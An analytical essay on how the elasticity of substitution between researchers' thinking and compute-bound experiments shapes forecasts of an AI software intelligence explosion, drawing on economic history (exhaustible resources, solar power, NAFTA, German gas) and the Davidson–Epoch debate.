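Economists often make assumptions about extreme ratios for convenience. Textbook growth models, for example, impose the Inada conditions to rule out awkward cases. These conditions require that an input's marginal product rise without limit as the input becomes scarce and fall to zero as it becomes abundant. Cobb–Douglas is the only CES function that satisfies them. The others fail because the marginal product of a scarce input approaches a finite value when σ is below one, and the marginal product of an abundant input stays above some positive value when σ is above one.

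*Inada Conditions Imply That Production Function Must Be Asymptotically Cobb–Douglas* (Barelli and Pessoa, 2003) extended this conclusion to production functions in general. Litina and Palivos (2008) corrected the paper in a comment, showing that the function need not behave like Cobb–Douglas even if σ approaches one.

The earlier path on which ρ follows −1/u shows why. As thinking grows, its marginal product falls to zero and that of experiments rises without limit, as the conditions require. But the output elasticity of thinking also falls to zero, whereas under Cobb–Douglas it would stay constant. σ need not converge at all. Moysan and Senouci's function, whose σ oscillates forever, also meets the conditions as capital becomes abundant, because capital's share settles between zero and one.

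The conditions also can't settle whether research has a ceiling, because one of them implies that it doesn't. Under constant returns, output equals K × F_K + L × F_L. With K fixed at one, progress is therefore at least as large as F_K, the marginal product of experiments. The condition that F_K rises without limit as thinking grows thus implies that progress does too, so anyone who believes that experiments impose a ceiling already rejects it.

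Baumgärtner (2004), in *The Inada Conditions for Material Resource Inputs Reconsidered*, argued that a physical material's marginal product cannot rise without limit as the material becomes scarce, because this would violate conservation of mass. However much labour a factory adds, it cannot make two tonnes of steel beams from one tonne of steel. Output per tonne of steel therefore has an upper limit, and so does the marginal product of steel. If σ is one or more at today's ratios, it must fall below one as labour per tonne of steel rises, and stay low enough over a wide enough range of ratios to keep output per tonne within that limit.

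This argument is harder to apply to research. Conservation of mass limits a product's weight but not its value, and scientific progress isn't measured by weight. A closer analogue might be information. Ten experiments with two possible outcomes each can distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses, however much researchers think about the results. But more thinking beforehand can produce better hypotheses, so that the same ten results settle a more important question. We also don't know how close today's laboratories are to such a limit. If they could still get a million times more out of each experiment, the limit would hardly affect a forecast for a millionfold increase in thinking, but if they could get only three times more, it would largely determine the forecast.

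### Doing the computation by hand

There is also an argument that computing power imposes no ceiling at all. Forethought, tentatively crediting the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, points out that an unlimited number of minds could do a neural network's calculations in their heads, and so could simulate any computational experiment without a computer. Thinking can therefore in principle replace compute completely, so ρ cannot stay negative in the limit.

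Forethought concedes that this is not feasible in practice, and a rough calculation shows how far away the limit is. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and 1,000 researchers who can each do one operation a second in their heads. The researchers could supply 1/10^17 of the chips' computing power. If the researchers' mental capacity grew a millionfold, they could supply a hundred-billionth.

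If thinking supplied a 10^17th of effective experiments at the start, instead of the 1 percent assumed in the last section's nested function, and the outer ρ is −0.4, then progress is still 5.6 times its present pace when thinking has grown a millionfold, and σ is still about 0.71. Progress reaches twice the old ceiling only when thinking has grown about 10^17-fold. The argument shows that the ceiling is not strictly permanent, but it gives no reason to expect a ρ close to zero when thinking has grown a millionfold.

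The swap would also defeat its purpose for AI systems, because they run on chips themselves. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations to produce each fragment of a word. If it worked out arithmetic itself, it would use far more computing power than running the same arithmetic directly on the chip.

The argument also applies only to experiments that are calculations. The result of training a neural network follows from the code, the data and the random numbers used, so enough thinking could in principle work it out. But whether a new drug damages the liver depends on facts about the human body that nobody has yet recorded. Unlimited minds could simulate the parts of biology that scientists understand, but they would still need measurements to start from and to check the results. AI research also depends on some such facts, such as how people use a new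 product or how many usable chips a new manufacturing process yields.

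## Past cases in which input ratios left the observed range

Economists have often predicted substitution at input ratios outside their data, and we can now check some of those predictions. The best-known cases concern exhaustible resources, solar power, international trade and the loss of Russian gas. Where we know the outcome, forecasters usually expected too little substitution. But these cases are a biased sample, and none of the ratios changed by anywhere near a factor of a million. Input ratios have varied much more in AI research, but there compute became abundant relative to thinking, while takeoff forecasts assume the reverse.

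### Living on a shrinking stock of oil

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome, warned that resource shortages could bring down the world economy. Many economists replied that capital could replace resources. In 1974 Robert Solow, and separately Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, studied an economy that accumulates capital as it draws less and less from a finite stock of a resource such as oil. Whether such an economy can sustain its consumption forever without technical progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource.

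If σ is above one, the economy can eventually do without oil. If σ is constant and below one, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the oil used. Stern (1996), in *Interpreting Ecological Economics in the Neoclassical Paradigm*, credits this property of CES to Toman and colleagues. Because of this limit, a finite stock of oil can produce only a finite total output over all future time, so consumption must eventually fall towards zero.

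If oil makes up 5 percent of costs and σ is 0.7, output per barrel can rise by at most about 1,100-fold under the ceiling formula. A stock that would last a century at today's rate of use could support at most about 110,000 years of today's output. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 2,000 years. Both figures assume unlimited capital from the start, so the true limits are lower.

Cobb–Douglas is the borderline case. Let output be Y = K^a × R^b, where K is capital, R is yearly oil use and labour is constant. If the economy invests the same amount every year, capital grows in proportion to time, t. Output then stays constant if R falls in proportion to t^(−a/b), and total oil use is finite only if a is larger than b. This was Solow's condition for sustaining consumption. It seemed easy to meet, because capital's share of income is much larger than that of natural resources.

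With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, oil use must fall to a millionth of its initial level by the time capital has grown tenfold. The ratio of capital to oil has then risen ten-millionfold, and the optimistic result holds only if σ stays at one throughout. In their 1979 textbook, *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources*, Dasgupta and Heal cautioned that past evidence may be a poor guide to substitution at large ratios of capital to resources.

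Nobody knows yet which side was right, because the world has never had to live on a shrinking flow of resources. World energy use, for example, has more than doubled since 1974. Without data, the two sides made different assumptions. According to Stern, David Pearce considered the assumed elasticity of substitution between resources and capital one of the fundamental differences between environmental and ecological economics.

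Ecological economists based their assumption partly on physics. Stern describes how Matthias Ruth modified a Cobb–Douglas function for the iron and steel industry so that it applied only to energy and materials above the thermodynamic minimum. A mill that uses twice the minimum energy might then respond to small price changes much like an ordinary Cobb–Douglas producer, but it could never cut its energy use by more than half. Islam reached a similar result by taking Houthakker's distribution of production methods and excluding those that need less than the physical minimum.

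Stern adds that a whole economy can have less room to substitute than a single firm. A factory can save fuel with better equipment, but making that equipment takes energy, and past some point it takes more than the equipment saves. AI laboratories face a similar problem if the extra thinking runs on chips that could have run experiments.

### Solar power in energy models

Many climate-economy models combine energy sources with a CES function. The modeller chooses the weights to match each source's share in a base year. As in the factory studies, when solar power's relative price falls by some factor, its relative quantity rises by that factor raised to the power σ. A source that starts small therefore needs a very large price fall to become large. Suppose solar starts with 0.1 percent of the market and becomes ten times cheaper relative to its rivals. Its share rises to 0.3 percent if σ is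 0.5, and to 9 percent if σ is 2. A source with no initial share stays at zero however cheap it becomes.

*Constant elasticity of substitution functions for energy modeling in general equilibrium integrated assessment models* (Kaya, Csala and Sgouridis, 2017) argues that CES functions fail to reproduce past energy transitions. The functions tend to extend present energy shares into the future, and so favour fossil fuels with carbon capture, biomass and nuclear power. The paper recommends treating suitable energy sources as perfect substitutes, or letting σ change over time.

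Solar power supplied about 0.15 percent of the world's electricity in 2010 and about 7 percent in 2024, so its ratio to all other generation rose roughly 50-fold. Over the same years, the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 percent. If other electricity cost the same throughout, these figures imply a σ of 1.7. With a σ of 0.5, solar's share would have reached only about 0.5 percent by 2024.

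A CES model with σ = 1.7 could have predicted solar's growth if its users had also predicted the fall in cost, but many of them did not. Creutzig and colleagues (2017), in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, traced the low forecasts largely to rapid technological learning and to policies that supported solar power. Subsidies also drove some of the 50-fold growth, so 1.7 probably overstates σ.

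Without cheap storage, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between solar and other sources of electricity should fall as solar's share grows, so estimates from its early years would be too high for later ones. A kilowatt-hour from a panel replaces one from a gas plant almost perfectly when solar supplies 1 percent of electricity. But once solar supplies most of the electricity at noon, adding panels does little to meet evening demand without storage.

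### Goods that hardly crossed the border

Trade economists often treat domestic and imported versions of a good as two inputs in a CES function, a method Paul Armington introduced in 1969. This method also handles small initial quantities poorly, because it predicts changes in proportion to them. If σ is 5 and a cut in import prices raises the relative price of domestic goods by 10 percent, the quantity of imports relative to domestic goods rises by about 60 percent. This is a large change for a good with $100 million of imports but a trivial one for a good with $10,000.

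Before the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, economists used applied general equilibrium models to forecast its effects. Timothy Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA* (2005) compared the forecasts of three of the most prominent models with what happened. The models drastically underestimated the growth of trade within North America and did poorly at predicting which industries would change most. Kehoe concluded that economists needed a new mechanism to explain large increases in trade in goods that had previously been traded little or not at all. The models also missed changes in productivity, so a wrong elasticity was only part of the problem.

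Kehoe and Ruhl (2013), in *How Important Is the New Goods Margin in International Trade?*, studied the least-traded goods in about 1,900 pairs of countries. These goods contributed substantially to trade growth after liberalisation, but their role hardly changed between countries with no major change in policy or economic structure. Forecasters using data from periods without such changes would therefore have had little warning of this growth.

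Ruhl (2008), in *The International Elasticity Puzzle*, offered an explanation for why models of short-run fluctuations need a σ of 1 to 2 to match the data, whereas models of trade liberalisation need 10 to 15. A relative price change that would raise imports relative to domestic goods by 15 percent with a σ of 1.5 would more than triple them with a σ of 12. Ruhl attributed the gap to the upfront cost of entering a foreign market. Firms pay it if they expect a tariff cut to last, but not for a price change that may reverse within a year. A laboratory might likewise reorganise its research around abundant thinking only once it expects the abundance to last.

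### A winter without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied more than half of Germany's gas. In March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists estimated in their paper *What if?* that German output would fall by 0.5 to 3 percent if the supply stopped. Industrial leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, then head of the chemical company BASF, suggested that a boycott could destroy the economy.

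The disagreement was largely about values of σ close to zero. A simple CES calculation, with gas at 1 percent of costs and supply down by 30 percent, shows how much these values matter:

| σ between gas and other inputs | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

Bachmann and colleagues used elasticities of substitution (σ) of 0.1 or less, which most people would describe as almost no substitution. Within that range, the implied outcome goes from a recession at σ = 0.1 to an economic catastrophe at σ = 0.

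Russia cut its gas deliveries to Germany over the summer of 2022 and stopped the main pipeline flow by early September. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) found in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany reduced its gas use by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. The economy had only a mild recession that winter. Germany also bought much more gas from other countries, so it never had to replace all the missing Russian gas with other inputs.

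A chemical plant that makes ammonia from gas may be unable to use less gas per tonne. But its customers can import ammonia instead, so the economy can substitute away from gas even if the plant cannot. Estimates from individual plants can therefore understate the elasticity of a larger system, as in Oberfield and Raval's account of manufacturing.

The outcome contradicts the prediction of collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the embargo debated in March. Firms had months to prepare, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily on support. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work. The input ratio also changed little, since a 20 percent fall in gas use with other inputs unchanged raises the ratio of those inputs to gas by only 25 percent.

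### Thirteen years of AI research

The history of AI research covers a far wider range of input ratios. A commenter on Forethought's note, apparently the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compared eight orders of magnitude of growth in compute with three or four in labour since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. If the two inputs were strong complements, compute should by now be nearly worthless at the margin, or labour should have been nearly worthless at the start. He thought neither was true.

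Suppose compute and labour have equal output elasticities today, and that since 2012 compute has grown by a factor of 10^8 and labour by a factor of 10^3.5. A ρ of −0.4 would then imply that the output elasticity of labour in 2012 was about 0.016, so doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by about 1 percent. Greenblatt doubted that labour had so little effect.

Suppose instead that the two inputs were equally valuable at the margin three or four years ago, when by his account laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute. If labour has not grown since, compute's output elasticity has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14, and unlimited cognitive labour could now speed up progress about 140-fold. If labour has tripled, the possible speedup is about 58-fold. He called this a compute overhang. In that case, even a strongly complementary CES function can allow a large acceleration,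 because past growth in compute has raised the ceiling on progress.

The observed pace of progress is less informative than these elasticities because it does not by itself favour one value of ρ. Cobb–Douglas implies that the combined research input grew more than 500,000-fold over the period, and a ρ of −0.4 implies about 18 million-fold. Software progress has not sped up nearly as much as either figure. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, new ideas can become harder to find as algorithms improve, and parallel work can bring diminishing returns. Either effect could offset most of the growth in research input.

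Greenblatt also asked people to imagine today's AI researchers if their only computer were a man with an abacus. With a ρ of −0.4, those researchers could conclude from the formula that modern chips would speed up their work only about fourfold. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, gave the same answer as for Bob, the lone slow researcher. He argued that with only an abacus, the output elasticity of thinking would be near zero instead of 0.5, so the fourfold figure would not apply. His reply is sound, and the abacus example provides little evidence about σ.

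In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make a more moderate comparison that is harder to dismiss. They imagine a laboratory with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects it to make much less progress should also expect a laboratory with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more. Otherwise the benefits of labour would have to run out at almost exactly the level that today's laboratories have reached.

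Under CES, cutting labour can slow progress more than adding labour speeds it up. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal elasticities today, a hundredth of the labour makes progress 26 times slower, but a hundred times the labour makes it only 3.9 times faster. For a tenfold change, the figures are about 4 and 2.4. Under Cobb–Douglas, a hundredfold change in either direction changes the pace tenfold. So someone who thinks a slow laboratory would lose about as much as a fast one would gain rejects strong complementarity.

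Davidson argued in defence that today's balance may be a coincidence, but that researchers' demand for more compute confirms it. He conceded that a slow laboratory could probably still use more compute, and pointed out that evolution produced intelligence through vast trial and error with almost no thought.

Evidence that compute can replace thinking does not show that thinking can replace compute. Greenblatt described a model in which more compute always speeds up progress, but more thinking multiplies the pace by at most a fixed factor. This would happen if researchers always learned more from a few large experiments than from many small ones, and could improve an experiment's design only so far. The model fits the past 13 years, in which compute grew and remained useful, but it still limits what AI researchers could add. Greenblatt found it odd that, in this model, thinking eventually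 becomes worthless even if compute grows in step with it. Davidson found this less odd, since researchers might learn nothing from an experiment with a billionth of the compute of a frontier model.

### Counting experiments instead of computing power

Davidson pointed out that the historical argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number may hardly have changed. He guessed that labour had grown 100-fold over the past decade, but only tenfold after adjusting for less able recruits and duplicated effort. If the number of experiments stayed constant, ρ is −0.4, and thinking and experiments have equal output elasticities today, then the output elasticity of thinking would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.5 over the decade. Nobody would have noticed this, so the historical record cannot rule out strong complementarity between thinking and large experiments.

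Davidson's original note had used the same history to argue the opposite. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. The note argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the CES formula. Suppose that over the past decade the number of experiments fell tenfold while effective thinking rose tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal elasticities today, the combined research input would still have risen about 2.6-fold, because thinking would have been the scarcer input at the start. Progress could have sped up or slowed down, depending on how much harder ideas became to find.

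It is unclear how far the number of experiments fell. A commenter noted that a company which raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training compute to run 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson believed laboratories had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports part of his concern. It describes innovations whose benefits depend on scale, so fast software progress may be difficult without larger training runs. But it calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck shaky.

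People also disagree about whether experiment size matters as much as this version assumes. In a discussion of the slow laboratories, one commenter imagined that nobody since 2012 could run an experiment larger than AlexNet. Extra compute might then have stopped helping, because there would have been too few people to plan so many small experiments. Another commenter replied that an automated search could have used the compute without much planning.

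### What the fall in prices implies

Another objection in the Forethought discussion was that compute has become far cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories would then buy more compute per researcher unless the two inputs were perfect complements, so growth in that ratio does not by itself show that they are good substitutes. This is correct, and what the record implies about substitutability depends on how much the relative price changed.

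If compute per researcher rose 10,000- to 100,000-fold and σ was 0.71, the price of compute relative to researchers' wages must have fallen between 400,000-fold and ten-million-fold. The actual fall was much smaller. Each of AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $500 and performed about 1.6 trillion operations a second. An H100, a chip that laboratories used widely a decade later, cost roughly $30,000 and performed about 2,000 trillion a second at low precision, or about 20 times as many operations per dollar. If wages also rose fivefold, the relative price fell a hundredfold, and the implied σ is between 2 and 2.5. The calculation is crude, but the result is close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute.

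Like their estimate, the result is weakened by ignoring the growing compute needs of larger models. Prices are therefore further evidence against low substitution between labour and raw compute, but they do not show how well thinking replaces near-frontier experiments.

Davidson mentioned two other ways to defend a low σ. Better tools may have made each researcher more productive, so that effective labour kept up with compute. Or duplicated effort may reduce the effective growth of one input more than the other. His example applied this penalty to labour, which would widen the gap between labour and compute. The defence works if the penalty applies to compute. If effective compute grew only as the square root of actual compute, its growth would fall from eight orders of magnitude to four, about the same as labour's. A laboratory that held its number of researchers fixed would still benefit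 less from thinking than Cobb–Douglas implies.

### How cases enter the record

| Case | Change in the input ratio | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustible resources | Small so far | Depends on σ at extreme ratios | Unknown |
| Solar power, 2010–2024 | About 50-fold | Shares stay near present levels | Share rose from 0.15 to 7 percent |
| North American trade | Very large only for some goods | Moderate growth | Much faster growth |
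| German gas, 2022–23 | About 1.25-fold | From a 0.5 percent loss to collapse | Mild recession |
| Compute per AI researcher | 10,000- to 100,000-fold | Compute's share of spending collapses if σ is 0.71 | No apparent collapse |

In the cases with a recorded outcome, estimates of σ left out changes people made later. Engineers cut the cost of solar panels, exporters entered new markets, and German firms imported goods they used to make from gas. Each change raised substitution above the level that existing methods allowed.

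The direction of the errors is less informative than it looks, because input ratios are more likely to leave the observed range when substitution is easy. Solar power's share could rise so much partly because solar was a good substitute for other electricity. A technology that replaced its rivals poorly would have stayed small, leaving no unforeseen growth to study. Researchers also have more reason to examine a forecast that was badly wrong than one that was roughly right.

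Computing shows that an input can become vastly more abundant without transforming everything else. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computer performance had improved at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. Suppose computation initially accounted for 1 percent of costs and its σ with all other inputs was 1.25. A trillionfold increase in computation would then raise output more than 500-fold with other inputs fixed. Actual output per person in rich countries rose by a far smaller factor, even with growth in the other inputs. This does not establish that σ is below one, because Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) with the same cost share would raise output by only a third.

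A millionfold increase in thinking would cover six orders of magnitude. Solar power's growth covers less than two, and the German gas shock about a tenth of one. The AI record covers four or five, but in the opposite direction. The ratio would also change for a different reason in a takeoff. Solar power's share could grow only by replacing other sources of electricity, whereas better AI software could multiply a laboratory's thinking even if the extra thinking were a poor substitute for experiments.

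## What the estimates say about AI takeoff: the dispute

No past case reaches the ratios a takeoff would involve, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give elasticities estimated in ordinary industries. Some treat them as a base rate for AI research. Others treat them as a weak starting point that more specific arguments should override, or doubt that they are informative about extreme ratios at all.

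### Complementarity as the default

The base-rate argument comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Epoch's earlier work had suggested that if researchers' effort were the only input to AI research, self-sustaining software acceleration would be about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett think effort is probably not the only input, because research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, but admit that it doesn't establish how strongly compute and researchers' effort complement each other.

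To judge that, they look at the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. They cite Oberfield and Raval's σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, and argue that a σ this low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Their argument would be stronger with Gechert and colleagues' preferred average, which is 0.3.

Erdil and Barnett add that researchers have already automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, without a dramatic acceleration in science. Suppose a tool makes a task that took a fifth of researchers' time 100 times faster. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it speeds up by about 25 percent. If the tasks combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, it speeds up 2.5-fold. The modest gains so far look more like the first case. But this evidence concerns substitution between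 research tasks, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that it does not directly measure how well thinking substitutes for experiments.

They acknowledge that they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and that the evidence is too poor to rule out a value of one or more. They conclude that, without better evidence, forecasters should treat a software-only takeoff as unlikely.

An obvious objection is that a factory is a poor comparison for a research laboratory. Erdil and Barnett could reply that every comparison is imperfect, and that a forecaster who rejects this one still needs a starting point. If complementarity is common across very different industries, anyone who claims that AI research is an exception needs to explain why. That is a reasonable argument about σ at today's ratio, but it gives no reason to expect σ to stay the same as the amount of thinking grows a millionfold.

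### What would end after one order of magnitude

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson wrote that he was not sure where the "less than an order of magnitude" came from. A standard growth model of AI research gives a possible derivation. In this model

growth rate of software ∝ F^λ / S^β

where S is the level of software and F is the combined input of thinking and experiments. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI systems do all the thinking, cognitive labour grows in proportion to S. One percent better software then raises F by s percent, where s is the output elasticity of thinking, and changes the growth rate by λs − β percent. Progress accelerates only while s is above β/λ.

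*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, has median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so the acceleration lasts only while s stays above 0.42. If s starts at 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, it falls below that level once software has improved 2.3-fold. With milder complements, at a ρ of −0.2, which Davidson considers plausible, the acceleration still ends early, after a 5.4-fold improvement. Epoch's claim holds whenever λ/β is below about 3.5. Published central estimates of this ratio run from 0.8 to 4, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so the claim holds for most of them.

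But progress can stay fast after it stops accelerating. Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. After their allowance for duplicated work, this equals about 230 times as much thinking. The next table keeps their median values but lets σ differ from one. It assumes that thinking and experiments have equal output elasticities today, that software has recently doubled every three months, and that software is far from any physical limit.

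| ρ | σ | Speed-up when AI takes over | Pace after that | Months until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | accelerates | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.5 | slows | 6.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.3 | slows | 15 |

At the recent pace, a thousandfold improvement would take 30 months. With Epoch's σ, it would take 15 months, which few people would call an explosion. With a σ of 0.83, it would take less than a quarter of the original 30 months, even though progress slows from the moment AI takes over. So a forecaster can agree with Epoch that the acceleration would fade and still expect several years of software progress within one year.

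### Davidson's case for a weak prior

Davidson accepts economic estimates as a starting point, but he thinks AI research probably has a higher σ. He calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate so far from data in which the input ratio often varies only twofold. This is a reason to trust the estimates less, but it does not show whether they are too low or too high. His other arguments favor a higher σ.

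One objection is that the estimates count workers and do not allow for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4, which caps progress at 5.7 times the present pace. If the researchers are right, either ρ is higher or ability does something that extra labour cannot, such as getting more information out of each experiment.

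If a brilliant researcher is simply equivalent to a hundred ordinary ones, greater ability makes L grow faster but leaves the ceiling unchanged, whereas ability that doubles what a laboratory learns from each experiment also doubles the ceiling. Economists have little data on which is closer to the truth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the standard model treats better software as more AI labour, and so describes a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. It presents the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use research to become more intelligent.

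In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill were less sure that including intelligence would lead models to forecast a faster takeoff. Greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research. But if the research also aims to produce intelligence, past progress may have been slower than the usual measures of software efficiency suggest, which would lower the estimated returns.

Davidson also argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. The switch to new methods, which in Jones's account raises σ to one, might then happen so quickly that an observer would see only the higher value. But such a fast switch is possible only if the laboratory can find those methods without waiting for experiments.

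### Cheaper experiments

Davidson next argues that the input treated as fixed may also grow. Laboratories use compute to run experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Thinking and experiments would then grow together, so the input ratio would not change and nobody would need to extrapolate σ.

Sceptics reply that better software does not allow more near-frontier experiments, because laboratories use it to build more capable models. The truth could lie in between. Suppose that when software improves by a factor S, thinking grows by S and the number of useful experiments by S^θ. If θ is one, Davidson is right, and if θ is zero, the sceptics are. One percent better software now raises the combined research input by

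s + θ(1−s) percent

As thinking becomes abundant relative to experiments, s can fall towards zero, but this sum cannot fall below θ. With Forethought's median values, the acceleration continues as long as the sum is above 0.42. If θ itself is above 0.42, the acceleration therefore continues at any σ until software approaches physical limits. If θ is 0.2 and ρ is −0.4, the acceleration ends when software has improved about 22-fold, compared with 2.3-fold if θ is zero.

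So θ can matter more than σ. The value of θ depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. This is an engineering question, and factory data provide no evidence about it.

### Many routes to better AI

Davidson lists his arguments roughly from least to most important, and the last is that a laboratory needs only one method that works. It might learn from small experiments, design better experiments, collect better data or build better tools around existing models. Each route could have its own ρ, and the laboratory would choose the best one, so compute would be a bottleneck only if it limited every route.

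This argument can be correct and still make little difference to a forecast. Suppose the laboratory's present route has a ρ of −0.4, while another has a ρ of zero but yields only a hundredth as much progress today. The second route overtakes the first when thinking has grown about 310,000-fold. At a millionfold, it brings progress to 10 times its present pace, compared with 5.6 times on the first route. If the second route yielded a tenth as much progress today, it would overtake the first at about 2,600-fold and bring progress to 100 times its present pace at a millionfold. We therefore can't tell how much the neglected routes would help without knowing how productive they are now.

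### Reasoning backwards from a top speed

Davidson bases his own estimate of ρ on how much an unlimited number of researchers could speed up software progress. He finds a cap below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because these researchers could, for example, optimise every part of the software and stop bad experiments early. With α = 0.5, a cap of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3, and a cap of 30 to a ρ of −0.2. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and zero.

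The conversion is a single formula:

ρ = −ln 2 / ln(top speed)

Putting the resulting ρ back into the CES function gives the same top speed, so ρ used this way restates a judgement about speed and adds no evidence for it. A sceptic who believes that unlimited thinking would speed up progress only fivefold can use the same formula to get a ρ of −0.43, or a σ of 0.70, the figure Epoch borrowed from manufacturing. Davidson grants that a sceptic could defend a low top speed.

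The conversion also depends on α. A top speed of 30 gives a ρ of −0.35 if α is 0.3 and −0.10 if α is 0.7. Davidson could therefore agree almost exactly with Epoch on ρ and still keep his view about speed, if they took compute to be less important today than he assumes.

Davidson's judgement still has some value because he based it on conversations with AI researchers about specific improvements, which may be better evidence about AI research than data from factories. But it should be weighed as an opinion about research speed. Few people have useful intuitions about unlimited thinking, and a question about a specific increase in thinking is probably easier to answer.

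Davidson and Houlden report five researchers' estimates of how much faster AI would progress with 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Asked directly, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Asked about each source of improvement separately, they gave estimates that combined to 14. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the paper assumes, software progress alone would speed up 10-fold or 28-fold. With α = 0.5 and the same allowance for duplicated work, the answers to the direct question imply a σ of 0.90, which would make the inputs complements, while the answers to the separate questions imply a σ of 1.2, which would make them substitutes.

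Davidson's judgement sets the top speed, and the CES formula adds the shape of the curve between today and that speed. He uses this shape to infer that compute bottlenecks are unlikely to stop a software explosion early but could do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. With a ρ of −0.2, progress approaches its ceiling of 32 very slowly. But his judgement about top speed would also fit a Cobb–Douglas curve that rises to 32 and then stops. That curve would have the same output elasticity today but would hit the ceiling after a thousandfold increase in input.

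### The probabilities

In April 2025, Davidson put the chance of a large software explosion at 10 to 40 percent, and called the numbers very tentative. He defined it as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a five-order increase would fit about five years of AI progress into one.

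In August, he and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The five-year threshold lies between the three- and ten-year ones, so the two sets of estimates are roughly compatible.

They treat σ differently. Davidson's April range was meant to allow for compute bottlenecks, and he wrote then that a ρ of zero was probably a bit too high. The August model sets ρ to zero, an assumption described there as important. Its range for the initial speed-up, 2 to 32, covers some of the effect of a lower σ. But after that speed-up, s stays at its starting value throughout the explosion, whereas in the earlier table a ρ of −0.2 cut s to 0.25 before the explosion began. The 60 and 20 percent are therefore best read as probabilities that assume thinking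 and experiments do not become harder to substitute for each other.

### The claim that the estimates say almost nothing

The most sceptical position is that learning σ near today's ratio should barely change what we expect if that ratio rises a millionfold. Someone who accepts this could still have strong views about takeoff for other reasons.

Published versions of this argument usually claim slightly less. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that the growth model as a whole was developed for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, while forecasters apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The economist Peter Pedroni, quoted in an online essay about automated AI research, agreed "completely that the CES production function is not appropriate". The essay objected that the function describes output from the inputs of a single period, while an intelligence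 explosion depends on how discoveries accumulate. That is true, but a modeller can represent accumulation by putting a CES function inside a growth model, as in the calculations above, although this doesn't solve the problem of extrapolating σ.

The clearest example is a dispute over another of Barnett's forecasts, in which he estimated how much the economy would grow if AI multiplied the remote workforce a thousandfold. With an optimistic σ of 10 between remote and other work, output rose about 300-fold. A critic then split the economy into an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each needing both kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. At first, customers could easily switch from bricklaying to accounting, so the economy as a whole still had a σ of about 10. But once they had switched, no further substitution was possible, and output levelled off at about 2.3 times its starting level.

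That example weakens the optimists' case, just as the earlier examples in which σ rises weaken the pessimists'. Someone who dismisses a σ estimate of 0.7 because the data cover too narrow a range must also dismiss an estimate of 2.6 for the same reason.

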